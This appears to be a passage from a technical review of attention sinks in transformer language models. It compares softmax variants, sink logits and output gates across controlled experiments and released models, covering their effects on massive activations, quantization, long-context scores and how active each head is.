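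Rectified-only softmax helps to separate two properties of softpick, which gives some tokens a weight of exactly zero and doesn't require the weights to add up to a fixed total. Rectified-only softmax gives exact zeros to 61% of token pairs, but its weights still sum to one whenever at least one score is positive. A quarter of its heads have sinks, so exact zeros are evidently not enough to prevent them. Su and colleagues place softpick in a family of "normalization-free" methods, in which tokens don't compete for weight. This label is misleading because softpick divides by a denominator that includes every visible token. The important difference from softmax is that softpick's weights have no fixed total.

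Off-by-one softmax did far worse here than in the experiments of Kaul and colleagues, where the first token rarely received the most attention. The measures differ, but text length may also explain part of the gap. The models here trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, while Kaul and colleagues used at most 1,024 in the experiments they describe. The extra 1 in the denominator has little effect in a long text, so a head may still need a sink to output nothing.

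These runs are too short to give a reliable ranking. Over the full training, the softmax model's sink rate rose from 35% to 63% and its kurtosis from 6,453 to 33,511. The other variants might also change, at different rates. Zuhri and colleagues didn't run capability tests on models trained this briefly, so the table doesn't show which variant makes the best language model.

### Do the heads still do the same jobs?

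Training models that differ only in the normaliser gives strong evidence about causes. Together, the sigmoid, off-by-one and softpick experiments show that requiring weights to sum to one produces most first-token sinks in models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They give much less information about individual heads, because two models with similar loss predict text about equally well overall but could divide the work among their heads quite differently.

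A head's number also doesn't identify its counterpart in a separately trained model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with all their matrices, leaves the model's output unchanged, so head 4 of layer 10 in one model has no necessary relation to head 4 of layer 10 in another. Even if both models start from the same random parameters, their training diverges as soon as the normaliser changes the first update. Zuhri and colleagues nonetheless display the maps of same-numbered heads side by side and describe softmax heads with sinks as becoming selective or switching off under softpick.

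Experiments on simpler models provide some evidence that the normaliser affects how heads divide their work. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies tasks in which the answer depends on one relevant token in the input. Heads with off-by-one softmax attended more to that token and specialised more than heads with ordinary softmax. In an experiment with digits, every softmax head learned a mixture of digits, while heads with another modified softmax learned distinct patterns. If the same happens in language models, a head with a changed normaliser may be easier to describe because it does a narrower job, rather than because its attention map shows more clearly what a softmax head was already doing.

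## Models trained from scratch with gated heads

An output gate lets a head output nothing without an attention sink, but it also adds parameters and a non-linear step to every attention layer. If adding gates improves a model, the ability to output nothing may be only part of the reason.

### Outliers and idle heads

BERT stopped working when Bondarenko and colleagues rounded its activations to 8 bits. To investigate, they recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean in the outputs of two late feed-forward layers. More than 97% of these outliers were on separators, full stops and commas, and all of them lay in seven hidden dimensions.

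To find the heads responsible, they matched each hidden dimension to the head whose output fills the corresponding slice of 64 numbers. This link is weak, because the output projection mixes the heads' results before they reach the residual stream. The attention patterns are better evidence. In some texts, a head put almost all its weight on separators and punctuation with small value vectors. In others, it split its weight between these tokens and ordinary words, which produced a scaled-down update.

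Bondarenko and colleagues then trained three kinds of model with softmax, clipped softmax and gates, using two random seeds for each. BERT has 109 million parameters, OPT (a left-to-right language model) has 125 million, and ViT (an image classifier) has 22 million. The last column gives results after rounding weights and activations to 8 bits.

| Model | Attention | Largest activation | Full precision | 8-bit |
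|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (perplexity) | Softmax | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped softmax | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT (perplexity) | Softmax | 87.7 | 15.96 | 39.46 |
| | Clipped softmax | 63.2 | 16.29 | 37.22 |
| | Gated | 8.7 | 15.55 | 16.02 |
| ViT (accuracy) | Softmax | 81.1 | 80.98% | 79.62% |
| | Clipped softmax | 73.7 | 80.89% | 79.77% |
| | Gated | 79.8 | 81.01% | 79.82% |

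Both changes kept BERT's perplexity low after 8-bit quantization. The gate in the table is a small network with one hidden layer. Linear gates left larger outliers, between 71 and 177, but 8-bit perplexity was still only about 5.

The OPT and ViT rows compare models with the same normalisation settings, unlike the paper's summary table, which makes the two methods look better than they are. The table's softmax baselines have outliers of 340 for OPT and 359 for ViT, but the modified OPT models also had weight decay on their normalisation scales, and the modified ViT models had an extra normalisation layer near the input. In ViT, that layer alone raised 8-bit accuracy from 69.2% to 79.6%, and the gate added only 0.2 points. The gate alone reached 79.2%, so either change alone gives most of the improvement. In OPT, the gate helped a great deal with or without the weight decay.

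Clipped softmax failed in OPT, where it raised kurtosis from 2,080 to about 19,700 and left 8-bit perplexity almost as bad as with ordinary softmax. Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation for this. Gates were less effective in a larger OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters. They cut 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, still well above the gated model's 12.2 before rounding.

Bondarenko and colleagues also added gates to an already trained model, a released version of OPT with 1.3 billion parameters. They doubled each gate's value so that the gates, which started half open, initially left the heads' outputs unchanged. After 4,000 steps of further training, the largest activation was 51, compared with 79 after ordinary fine-tuning. The gated training also penalized large feed-forward outputs, so the gates may not account for the whole difference.

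### Which gates remove the sink

Qiu and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested gates at a much larger scale. They trained more than 30 variants of two designs: a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active for each token, and dense models with 1.7 billion. For the runs in the table below, they trained the mixture-of-experts model on 400 billion tokens. They calculated the largest activation by averaging the highest value in each layer's output across layers.

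| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Output, per dimension | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Output, per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Output, same gate for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Value vectors, per dimension | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Output, fixed after training | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
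| Output, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own output gate that depends on the current token and can close. The last four gates each lack one of these properties, and with them the first token still receives at least 29.7% of attention. This is expected if heads use sinks to abstain, because each head would need to cut its output to almost nothing at different tokens.

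Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 7-billion-parameter models, trained on 100 billion tokens:

| What the gate depends on | Gates | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current hidden state | One per dimension | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current hidden state | One per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state | One for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
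| Token embedding | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Position in the text | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | One per dimension | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |

In the token-embedding row, the gate depends only on which word is present, and most of the sinks remain. A gate that reads the hidden state, which also contains context, removes nearly all of them. Whether a head abstains therefore seems to depend partly on context. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that an ordinary sink is a learned gate of this kind, which a model stops using once it has an explicit one.

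Removing the sinks barely changed perplexity in these models, except in the 15-billion-parameter model, where it fell by 4.4%. Neither paper reports how much its results vary between random seeds.

### Why gates on the value vectors leave the sink

A value gate acts in the same way at every later query. It reduced massive activations almost as much as an output gate in the 15-billion-parameter model, but left the first token with 29.7% of attention. A short calculation by Wang helps to explain why. If token $j$ has gate value $g_j$, write $Z_i = \sum_j g_j A_{ij}$ for the average gate value that query $i$ meets, weighted by attention. The head's result is then

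$$r_i = Z_i \sum_j B_{ij} v_j, \qquad B_{ij} = g_j A_{ij} / Z_i$$

The weights $B_{ij}$ sum to one, and $Z_i$ scales the head's whole output. To output nothing at one query but not at another, the head has to put its weight on tokens with closed gates at the first and on tokens with open gates at the second. It therefore still needs a sink, but it doesn't have to learn a tiny value vector for the sink, because the gate can remove that vector.

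Wang's models with 124 million parameters behave this way. With a value gate, the first token received 7.1% of attention, slightly more than the 6.0% under plain softmax. The first token's value vector had an ordinary length before the gate suppressed it.

Massive activations may disappear for a related reason. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) traces them to the gradients that reach a sink token during training. If $G_i$ is the gradient at the head's weighted average for query $i$, the gradient at the first token's value vector is

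$$\sum_i A_{i1} G_i$$

Nearly every query contributes to this sum when the first token is a sink. The normalisation layer before attention divides the gradient by the size of the token's hidden state, so a huge hidden state protects the token from very large updates. A nearly closed value gate also weakens the gradient, which makes the huge hidden state less necessary. This account fits the finding that scaling the values during training suppresses massive activations but leaves sinks in place. Qiu and colleagues didn't measure these gradients, so this explanation of their result is plausible but untested.

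*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) extends the argument to output gates. It shows that an output gate also weakens the gradients that pass through a sink's value vector, and argues that gates therefore do more than shrink each head's output.

### Better predictions without closing a gate

The per-dimension output gate lowered perplexity by 0.265 in the 15-billion-parameter model. The 201 million parameters it adds explain little of this drop. Sixteen more query heads, which add the same number of parameters, lowered perplexity by 0.073, and four more experts, which add 400 million, lowered it by 0.062. One gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity by 0.234.

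Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to non-linearity. $W_V$ and $W_O$ act as a single matrix when there is no non-linear step between them. The rank of that matrix is limited to the length of a head's vectors, which is 128 in this model. Each group of eight query heads also shares one value matrix, which limits the heads further. Adding a non-linear step between $W_V$ and $W_O$ lets a head compute more kinds of output.

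To test this, Qiu and colleagues trained models with changes that don't allow a head to close:

| Change to each head's result, before $W_O$ | Perplexity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise its length | 5.847 | 0.179 |
| Add a function of the current token, with a non-linear step | 5.821 | 0.205 |
| Add a function of the current token, without one | 5.882 | 0.144 |
| Apply a non-linear function to each entry | 5.975 | 0.051 |
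| Multiply by a gate limited to 0.5–1 | 5.900 | 0.126 |

In the normalised heads, a sink with a tiny value vector no longer works as a no-op, so a head can abstain only if $W_O$ maps its result to almost nothing. Normalisation therefore makes abstaining harder, yet it produced two thirds as much improvement as the best gate.

Non-linearity doesn't explain all the results either. The third change, which adds only a linear function of the current token, lowered perplexity by 0.144, whereas a non-linear function on its own lowered it by 0.051. The linear function adds as many parameters as the sixteen extra query heads but helped about twice as much. It may help because it gives each head direct access to the current token, whatever the head attends to.

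Qiu and colleagues also report that a gate placed after $W_O$ has almost no effect (perplexity was 6.017), which they attribute to the lack of a non-linear step between $W_V$ and $W_O$. But the layer has already added its heads' outputs together by that point, so this gate can't silence one head without affecting the others. The result is equally consistent with the view that individual heads need to be able to output nothing.

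### Higher learning rates and longer texts

Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward layers of the dense models to compensate for the gates' parameters. With the same learning rate, gates lowered perplexity by 0.8% in a 28-layer model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and by 3.6% in a 48-layer model trained on 1 trillion. The gates also nearly eliminated the sudden jumps in loss that interrupted training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

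Gating made the 48-layer models much more tolerant of high learning rates. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the peak learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008 in runs of 400 billion tokens, the softmax model's perplexity rose from 7.42 to 9.20, while the gated model's rose only from 7.29 to 7.33. In runs of 1 trillion tokens, the softmax model diverged at 0.008, while the gated model reached a perplexity of 7.08. The higher rate improved the gated models' perplexity little or not at all, but it raised their scores on several tests. In the shorter runs, for example, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 32.4% to 36.6%.

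An extra normalisation after each block also let the softmax model train stably at 0.008 without gates, with a perplexity of 7.41. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the same kind of normalisation removed most of the massive activations but left the sink rate almost unchanged. Capping the size of each layer's outputs at 300 or 100 did not restore stable training, so large activations are probably not the only cause of instability.

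Gates had their largest effect when Qiu and colleagues extended the models to longer texts. They first trained the 3.5-trillion-token models further on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens with a method called YaRN. The table gives scores on RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining information in long texts:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
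|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, before stretching | 88.9 | 79.5 | – | – |
| Gated, before stretching | 90.6 | 79.8 | – | – |
| Softmax, after stretching | 82.9 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.7 |
| Gated, after stretching | 88.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

Before stretching, the two models were equally good at 32,000 tokens, so sinks did not harm the softmax model at lengths it had trained on. Qiu and colleagues suggest that stretching the position encoding disturbs the attention scores on which sinks depend. An output gate is computed from the current token's hidden state alone, without comparing positions, so stretching should affect it less. If this is right, much of the gated model's advantage after stretching comes from abstaining without a sink. Qiu and colleagues did not test another kind of sink-free model, such as one with a learned sink logit, so it is unclear whether the benefit is specific to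 gates.

### Outliers that rescale everything else

In a later paper from the Qwen team, Qiu, Huang and colleagues propose that attention sinks and residual sinks (the hidden dimensions that are unusually large on nearly every token) serve the same function in different parts of the model. Their hypothesis, outlier-driven rescaling, is that a model uses one very large value together with a normalisation step to control the size of the other values.

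In attention, the large value is the sink token's score, which sets the implicit gate $1 - A_{i1}$ on what the other tokens contribute. In the residual stream, the large value is an entry $h_d$ of the hidden state $h$. Let $r = |h_d|/\lVert h \rVert$ be its size relative to the whole vector. After normalisation, suppose the trained scale for dimension $d$ is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest scale, $\lambda_{\max}$. The root-mean-square size of the result is then at most

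$$\lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1 - r^2) + \epsilon^2 r^2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.006$, this limit is 0.87 times $\lambda_{\max}$ when $r$ is 0.5 and 0.14 times when $r$ is 0.99.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested the hypothesis in models with 2 billion parameters and 120 billion training tokens:

| Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
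| Activations capped at 100 | – | diverged |
| Normalisation replaced by a function of each entry | 73 | 2.216 |
| Output gates | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Output gates, activations capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Output gates, normalisation replaced | 32 | 2.041 |
| Output gates, normalisation replaced, gates there too | 53 | 1.969 |
| Output gates, trained scale before normalisation | 640 | 1.954 |
| Output gates, gates after normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

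The capped models are good evidence that gates replace something useful. Training without gates diverged when activations were capped at 100, while training with gates succeeded even at a cap of 10. Most of the other losses are too close together to rank from single runs. For example, the cap of 10 raised the loss by 0.003, which is less than the differences between seeds in Wang's 350-million-parameter models, so it doesn't show that a gated model still needs its remaining outliers.

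The runs without normalisation are harder to interpret. Gates undid nearly all the damage from replacing normalisation, as the hypothesis predicts. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues made the same replacement in their 7-billion-parameter model, which had no gates, and perplexity didn't get worse. Their peak learning rate was 0.0003, while Qiu, Huang and colleagues used 0.0043 for most runs and could train the model without normalisation only at 0.0005. Rescaling by outliers may therefore matter mainly for training at high learning rates. Qiu, Huang and colleagues say they don't know why training needs such rescaling.

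#### Why large activations remain

Output gates only cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 2,800, and residual sinks may explain why it didn't fall further. Residual sinks are hidden dimensions whose activations are consistently larger than the rest on nearly all tokens. An output gate takes over the sink token's role in softmax, so the model no longer needs massive activations on that token. But the normalisation layers are unchanged, and the model still uses residual sinks to rescale their outputs. A gated model with 24.6 billion parameters still had one such dimension.

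Two further changes support this explanation because they act on normalisation rather than attention. The first gives every hidden dimension a trained scale just before normalisation, so an ordinary value can act as a large one there. It lowered the peak from 2,800 to 640. The second adds a gate after each normalisation layer and lowered the peak to 430.

Residual sinks aren't always this large. Output gates cut the largest activation to 202 in the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, and to 94 (an average over layers) in the 15-billion-parameter model. The size of the remaining outliers must also depend on the architecture and training settings. A large peak in a gated model is poor evidence that its heads are unable to output nothing, since the peak may come from a hidden dimension unrelated to idle heads.

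Lower peaks don't guarantee that a model compresses well either. All versions of the 24.6-billion-parameter design had output gates. Adding a trained scale before normalisation cut the peak from 1,960 to 988. But when weights and activations were rounded to 4 bits, the average test score of the model with this scale fell by 2.8 points, compared with 1.5 points for the model with output gates alone. Qiu, Huang and colleagues explain that the large values still occur inside the normalisation layer. Adding gates after normalisation instead reduced the need for these values more, and the model with those gates lost only 1.2 points.

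### How much of the gain comes from abstaining

Gated heads have outputs about as small on average as those of softmax heads, which can already output almost nothing by attending to sinks. In the gated model, the mean absolute value of a head's result was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which is close to the value in the softmax model. Gated heads produce much larger results before the gate than softmax heads do, so a mean gate value of 0.116 doesn't make their output a tenth of a softmax head's.

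The gates close selectively. Multiplying 0.71 by the mean gate value would give about 0.08, so the gates seem to suppress large results more than small ones. Qiu and colleagues also found more near-zero values after gating than after multiplying every result by the mean gate value.

The ablations give two rough estimates of how much abstaining through the gate lowers perplexity. The per-dimension output gate reduced perplexity by 0.265, and a gate that can't go below 0.5 reduced it by 0.126. The remaining 0.139, about half, requires gates that can close further. This probably overestimates the effect of abstention, because a per-dimension gate can also use its wider range to suppress only part of a head's output. A gate shared by all heads, which can't close for one head while staying open for another, still reduced perplexity by 0.225. Separate gates added only 0.040, or 15% of the total.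 This may underestimate the effect, since a shared gate still lets all the heads abstain together.

Adding only the ability to abstain also seems to have a modest effect. The learned sink logit in Wang's models lowered loss only slightly, and by less at 124 million parameters than at 10 million, perhaps because larger softmax models make better use of their sinks. Adding a value gate to the sink logit lowered loss by a further 0.0036 at 10 million parameters and 0.0054 at 124 million. Wang calls this further benefit noise filtering, because a value gate can weaken irrelevant information in the tokens a head reads. At 124 million parameters, it accounted for about half of the combined gain. For comparison, the output gate in the 15-billion-parameter model lowered loss by about 0.045. The proportions from Wang's experiments don't apply directly to output gates, which Wang didn't test and which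 can't filter tokens one by one.

The benefit of a gate also depends heavily on the size of the initial weights. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from two sizes of random weights. One was the usual standard deviation of $d^{-1/2}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to a layer, and the other was $d^{-1}$, which is smaller. With the usual weights, gates lowered loss by only about 0.004. With the smaller weights, the share of attention on the first token was about 11 percentage points higher without gates, and adding gates lowered loss by about 0.047. Hang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to removing the stronger sink, but their gates also add a non-linear step, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

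Abstaining through gates explains most of the fall in first-token attention, since gates that lack a property needed for abstaining leave much of the sink in place. It probably explains less than half of the fall in perplexity in the 15-billion-parameter model, where several changes that don't let heads abstain also lowered perplexity. It explains even less of the gain in stability, since extra normalisation stabilises training without removing the sinks.

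## What released models with these mechanisms look like inside

Several large models with downloadable weights now use learned sink logits or output gates. OpenAI's gpt-oss introduced the sink logit, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes a Xiaomi model that adopted it. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have a sink logit in every head so that the head can output nothing. *InfiX-V1* (November 2026) uses the same design. *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) keeps the attention layout of MiMo-V2-Flash and refers to an earlier report for the details, so it probably keeps the sink logit too.

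Alibaba's Qwen team chose gates for a model with 80 billion parameters. Alibaba Cloud's announcement of the model, *Qwen3-Next*, says that gates ease the limit on what a head can compute when $W_V$ and $W_O$ act as a single matrix. It says they also help eliminate attention sinks and massive activations, which keeps the model numerically stable. Qiu and colleagues confirm that the model uses the gate that did best in their experiments. The announcement also presents Qwen3.5 as a planned refinement of this architecture, and Fu and colleagues list Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 among the gated models. StepFun also uses gates in Step 3.5 Flash.

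| Model | Parameters | Mechanism | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 20 and 120 billion | Sink logit | Windowed and full layers alternate |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 309 billion | Sink logit | 39 with a 128-token window, 9 full |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 284 billion and 1.6 trillion | Sink logit | Recent tokens plus compressed blocks of earlier ones |
| Qwen3-Next | 80 billion | Gate per dimension | A quarter softmax, the rest linear attention |
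| Step 3.5 Flash | 196 billion | Gate per head | Three with a 512-token window for each full layer |

All five models also save computation by not using full attention in many or all of their layers, and the heads in windowed layers most need an explicit way to output nothing.

DeepSeek-V4's design gives another reason for a sink logit. Each stored vector serves as both key and value, and the model normalises it just before attention. An ordinary no-op sink combines a distinctive key with a tiny value vector, which is hard when the two are the same vector. A sink token could still contribute almost nothing if the head's output projection mapped its vector close to zero. DeepSeek-V4's first token still receives some attention, which may well add something to the output.

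### The developers' own comparisons

Xiaomi tested the sink logit in a dense model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens. The scores are percentages on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (BBH), trivia (TriviaQA) and mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH):

| Attention | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
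| Mostly 128-token windows, no sink logit | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, sink logit | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 |

With the sink logit, the windowed model matched or beat full attention on every test. This is good evidence that heads with short windows benefit from being able to abstain. No model combined full attention with a sink logit, so the comparison doesn't show whether the sink logit helps when heads can always attend to the first token. In Wang's small models with full attention, the benefit was slight.

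*InfiX-V1*, by contrast, reports that replacing three quarters of the full-attention layers with windowed ones made the model worse, even with a sink logit. In tests on a 16-billion-parameter model, giving the windowed layers more key and value heads recovered most of the lost performance. Gates combined with extra query heads had no obvious advantage over this simpler change.

StepFun compared the two mechanisms by training two versions of a model with 100 billion parameters on about 250 billion tokens, one with a fixed sink and the other with a gate on each head. According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, the gated version scored higher on all six tests, by 0.9 to 3.1 points, and averaged 64.4 against 62.5. The developers attribute the higher scores to the gate's dependence on the current token. However, Qiu and colleagues also improved their models with several gates that can't silence individual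 heads, so a better ability to output nothing may explain only part of the gain.

### Four models side by side

To see how these choices affect finished models, Qiu, Huang and colleagues ran the same texts through four released models and recorded their attention maps and hidden states. They averaged both over all layers and sorted the hidden dimensions by typical size, so a dimension with large values on every token appears as a vertical stripe.

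| Model | Mechanism | First-token attention sink | Massive activations | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | Strong | Yes, above 1,000 in two dimensions | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Output gates | Weak | No, the largest value is 38.5 | Yes |
| gpt-oss | Sink logit | Little or none | No | Yes |

Of the four models, the two with an explicit way for a head to output nothing lack massive activations, but all four have residual sinks. This is consistent with the controlled experiments. Massive activations and residual sinks can occur in the same dimension. In Qwen3-235B, dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also consistently large on most other tokens.

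The comparison is weaker evidence about causes, since the models differ in size, training data and architecture. Qwen3-Next, for example, uses linear attention, which doesn't need sinks, in three quarters of its layers. When Qiu, Huang and colleagues made the same substitution in their 2-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 1,800 without any gates, and adding gates lowered it to 1,100. Qwen3-Next's developers also applied weight decay to the normalisation scales because some had become abnormally large in Qwen3. The model's low peak of 38.5 probably results from all these changes together.

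### Does gpt-oss still have attention sinks?

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* examines gpt-oss layer by layer and finds both first-token sinks and massive activations, particularly in the middle layers. Qiu, Huang and colleagues write that the sink logit effectively removes attention sinks from real tokens in gpt-oss, but in the caption to their attention maps they write that all four models have sinks to varying degrees.

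Averaging over layers may explain much of the disagreement. The first-token sinks in gpt-oss rise and fall from one layer to the next, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* attributes this to the alternation of windowed and full attention. In a windowed layer, most tokens of a long text can't attend to the first token. If half the layers therefore have no sink, averaging over all layers halves the strength of the first-token stripe in the attention map. It also makes massive activations look smaller if they are confined to the middle layers.

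In the short training runs of Zuhri and colleagues, 8.78% of heads still had a first-token sink despite a learned sink logit. This is therefore less puzzling than it seems, and gpt-oss probably has some such heads too. If it has fewer, one possible reason is that every layer in the small model could see the first token throughout a text of 4,096 tokens, whereas half of gpt-oss's layers can't. Another is that the small model stopped after 10,000 steps, and its heads might have come to rely more on the sink logit with further training.

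If heads use the first token to add a fixed vector to their output, which a sink logit can't do, some first-token sinks may remain no matter how long the model is trained. Measuring the length of the first token's value vector would help test this. An ordinary length would suggest a broadcast sink, which adds such a vector, while a tiny length would suggest that some heads still use the token to abstain. The length was ordinary in Wang's small models with sink logits, which favours the broadcast explanation, but gpt-oss may differ.

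### Queries and keys without a sink

Fu and colleagues also compared how a head's queries and keys are arranged in different models. Using texts of about 2,000 tokens, they plotted the vectors in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. In models with ordinary attention, queries cluster near the first token's key and the other keys lie far from it. In models with a sink logit or gates, queries and keys are more spread out, and the first token's key has no special position.

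They argue that the clustering leaves queries too little room to vary, so that heads select tokens less precisely, especially in long texts. The plots don't establish this. Suppose that every query in a head is the sum of a shared vector $a$, which points towards the first token's key, and a part $\delta_i$ that varies. The difference between the scores of two other tokens is then

$$s_{ij} - s_{il} = \frac{(a + \delta_i) \cdot (k_j - k_l)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

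If the other keys all have the same component along $a$, then $a \cdot (k_j - k_l) = 0$, and the shared vector does not affect how the head ranks those tokens. The sink then uses only one of the 64 or 128 directions a head typically has. A two-dimensional plot exaggerates this loss because one of its axes is likely to be the direction that separates the first token from the rest.

A large effect also seems unlikely because Qiu and colleagues' softmax and gated models did almost equally well on long texts before the position encoding was stretched. The plots do show that the first token's key no longer has a special role when the model has an explicit mechanism, at least in the heads that Fu and colleagues chose to display.

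### How active each head is

Fu and colleagues compare heads across mechanisms using their importance score, which is a head's average gate value. For an ordinary head, they use an implicit gate, equal to 1 minus the attention weight on the first token. For a head with a sink logit, the gate is 1 minus the weight on the sink.

They measured this average for every head in many models, using 500 school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B (ordinary attention), gpt-oss-20B (sink logits) and Qwen3-Next (gates) all have some heads that are open most of the time and many that are nearly always close to shut. This contrast appears sharper in the larger models of the Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families.

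This "importance" score doesn't reliably measure how much a head matters. A head that acts only after an apostrophe, like the one in Gemma 7B, would score close to zero on almost any text even if it worked perfectly. Similarly, the gates of heads that specialise in other material would rarely open on a set of mathematics problems. Qwen3-Next has a gate for every dimension, so Fu and colleagues had to average the gates within each head. As a result, a head that passes on half its dimensions and blocks the rest can get the same score as one that halves them all.

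There is some evidence that low importance scores in ordinary models are meaningful. In Qwen3-8B, Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero in only the heads that give this token more than 0.75 of their attention weight on average, which are the heads with an importance below 0.25. Average accuracy on nine tests barely changed (70.36% before and 70.38% after), so these heads' attention to the first token does seem to be idle.

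Changing every head lowered the average to 64.10%, and the MMLU score fell from 75.42% to 50.27%. The paper calls the overall drop negligible, which is hard to accept. In heads with weaker sinks, the first token evidently adds something useful, so 1 minus its attention weight poorly measures what the head does. The larger Qwen3-14B lost only about one point on average.

#### Imbalance during training

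To follow how these differences develop, Fu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters using each of the three kinds of attention. Models of the same size share their training data and overall design, so comparing them is fairer than comparing the released models. The researchers measured imbalance as the coefficient of variation (CV) of head importance within each layer, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and averaged it over layers.

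Imbalance rose during training and then levelled off under all three kinds of attention. With gates it rose sharply near the start. It grew more gradually with the sink logit and with ordinary softmax, where it also fluctuated more. Fu and colleagues hypothesize that heads can become unequal only once they have a working gate. A gated model has one from the first step. A model with sink logits has to learn to put weight on the sink, while an ordinary model has to learn both to put weight on the first token and to shrink that token's value vector. The order in which imbalance appears supports this hypothesis.

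Part of the rise may come from the measure itself. Two heads with importances of 0.9 and 0.8 have a CV of 0.06. If both importances fall by 0.7, to 0.2 and 0.1, the gap between them is the same but the CV is 0.33. Since gates tend to settle at low values, a gated model can score as highly unbalanced even when its heads differ only modestly in absolute terms.

The division of heads into active and quiet ones therefore doesn't seem to depend on an explicit mechanism. It also appears in ordinary models, where the sink weights show it, at least for heads with a strong no-op sink. Gates and sink logits make the division easier to see, but they can miss some quiet heads. For example, if some gpt-oss heads still use the first token as a no-op sink, they would look more active than they are.

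These results also don't show that the same heads would be active with and without a gate, because a head in one trained model has no fixed counterpart in another. A low average doesn't show that a model would do equally well without the head, since testing that requires an intervention.

### Training heads to share the work

Fu and colleagues regard the imbalance as wasted capacity and call it "head collapse", by analogy with mixture-of-experts models that send nearly every token to the same few experts. Their remedy is an extra term in the training loss that penalises unequal importance:

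$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda \sum_{l=1}^{L} H \cdot \text{CV}_l^2$$

Here $\text{CV}_l$ is the coefficient of variation in layer $l$, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares the models trained from scratch with and without the penalty. Bits per byte measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better, and accuracy is an average over ten tests.

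| Size | Attention | Bits per byte, without | Bits per byte, with | Accuracy, without | Accuracy, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Softmax | 0.8152 | 0.8123 | 39.5% | 40.8% |
| | Sink logit | 0.8123 | 0.8116 | 40.3% | 41.1% |
| | Gated | 0.8176 | 0.8121 | 40.4% | 41.4% |
| 1B | Softmax | 0.7591 | 0.7562 | 42.6% | 43.4% |
| | Sink logit | 0.7583 | 0.7567 | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| | Gated | 0.7572 | 0.7547 | 42.7% | 44.0% |
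| 2B | Softmax | 0.7243 | 0.7198 | 45.5% | 46.8% |
| | Sink logit | 0.7226 | 0.7202 | 46.4% | 46.5% |
| | Gated | 0.7232 | 0.7197 | 46.3% | 47.7% |

Balancing improved both measures in all nine comparisons. Each gain is small enough that it might be due to the random seed, but nine out of nine is unlikely to be luck. The differences between mechanisms are less consistent. Without the balancing term, the models with sink logits have slightly higher accuracy at 1 and 2 billion parameters, although Fu and colleagues conclude that gates work best. With the term, the ordinary and gated 2-billion-parameter models predict text almost equally well. The clear advantage StepFun found for gates therefore doesn't appear here, perhaps because StepFun's model was much larger and used windows in most layers.

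The balancing term also affected when heads were active. In the ordinary 2-billion-parameter models, the same few heads in a layer dominated on every dataset. After balanced training, activity was spread more evenly across heads and varied with the kind of text. This suggests that the fixed hierarchy of heads results partly from the usual training method rather than from the requirements of language modelling.

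When Fu and colleagues applied the same term to Qwen3-8B, an already trained model, the dominant heads stayed open and almost all the others opened to match them. This satisfies the penalty, since raising every head's importance towards 1 reduces the CV, but it removes the selectivity that made the gates useful. They therefore exempted the most active heads in each layer and balanced only the rest.

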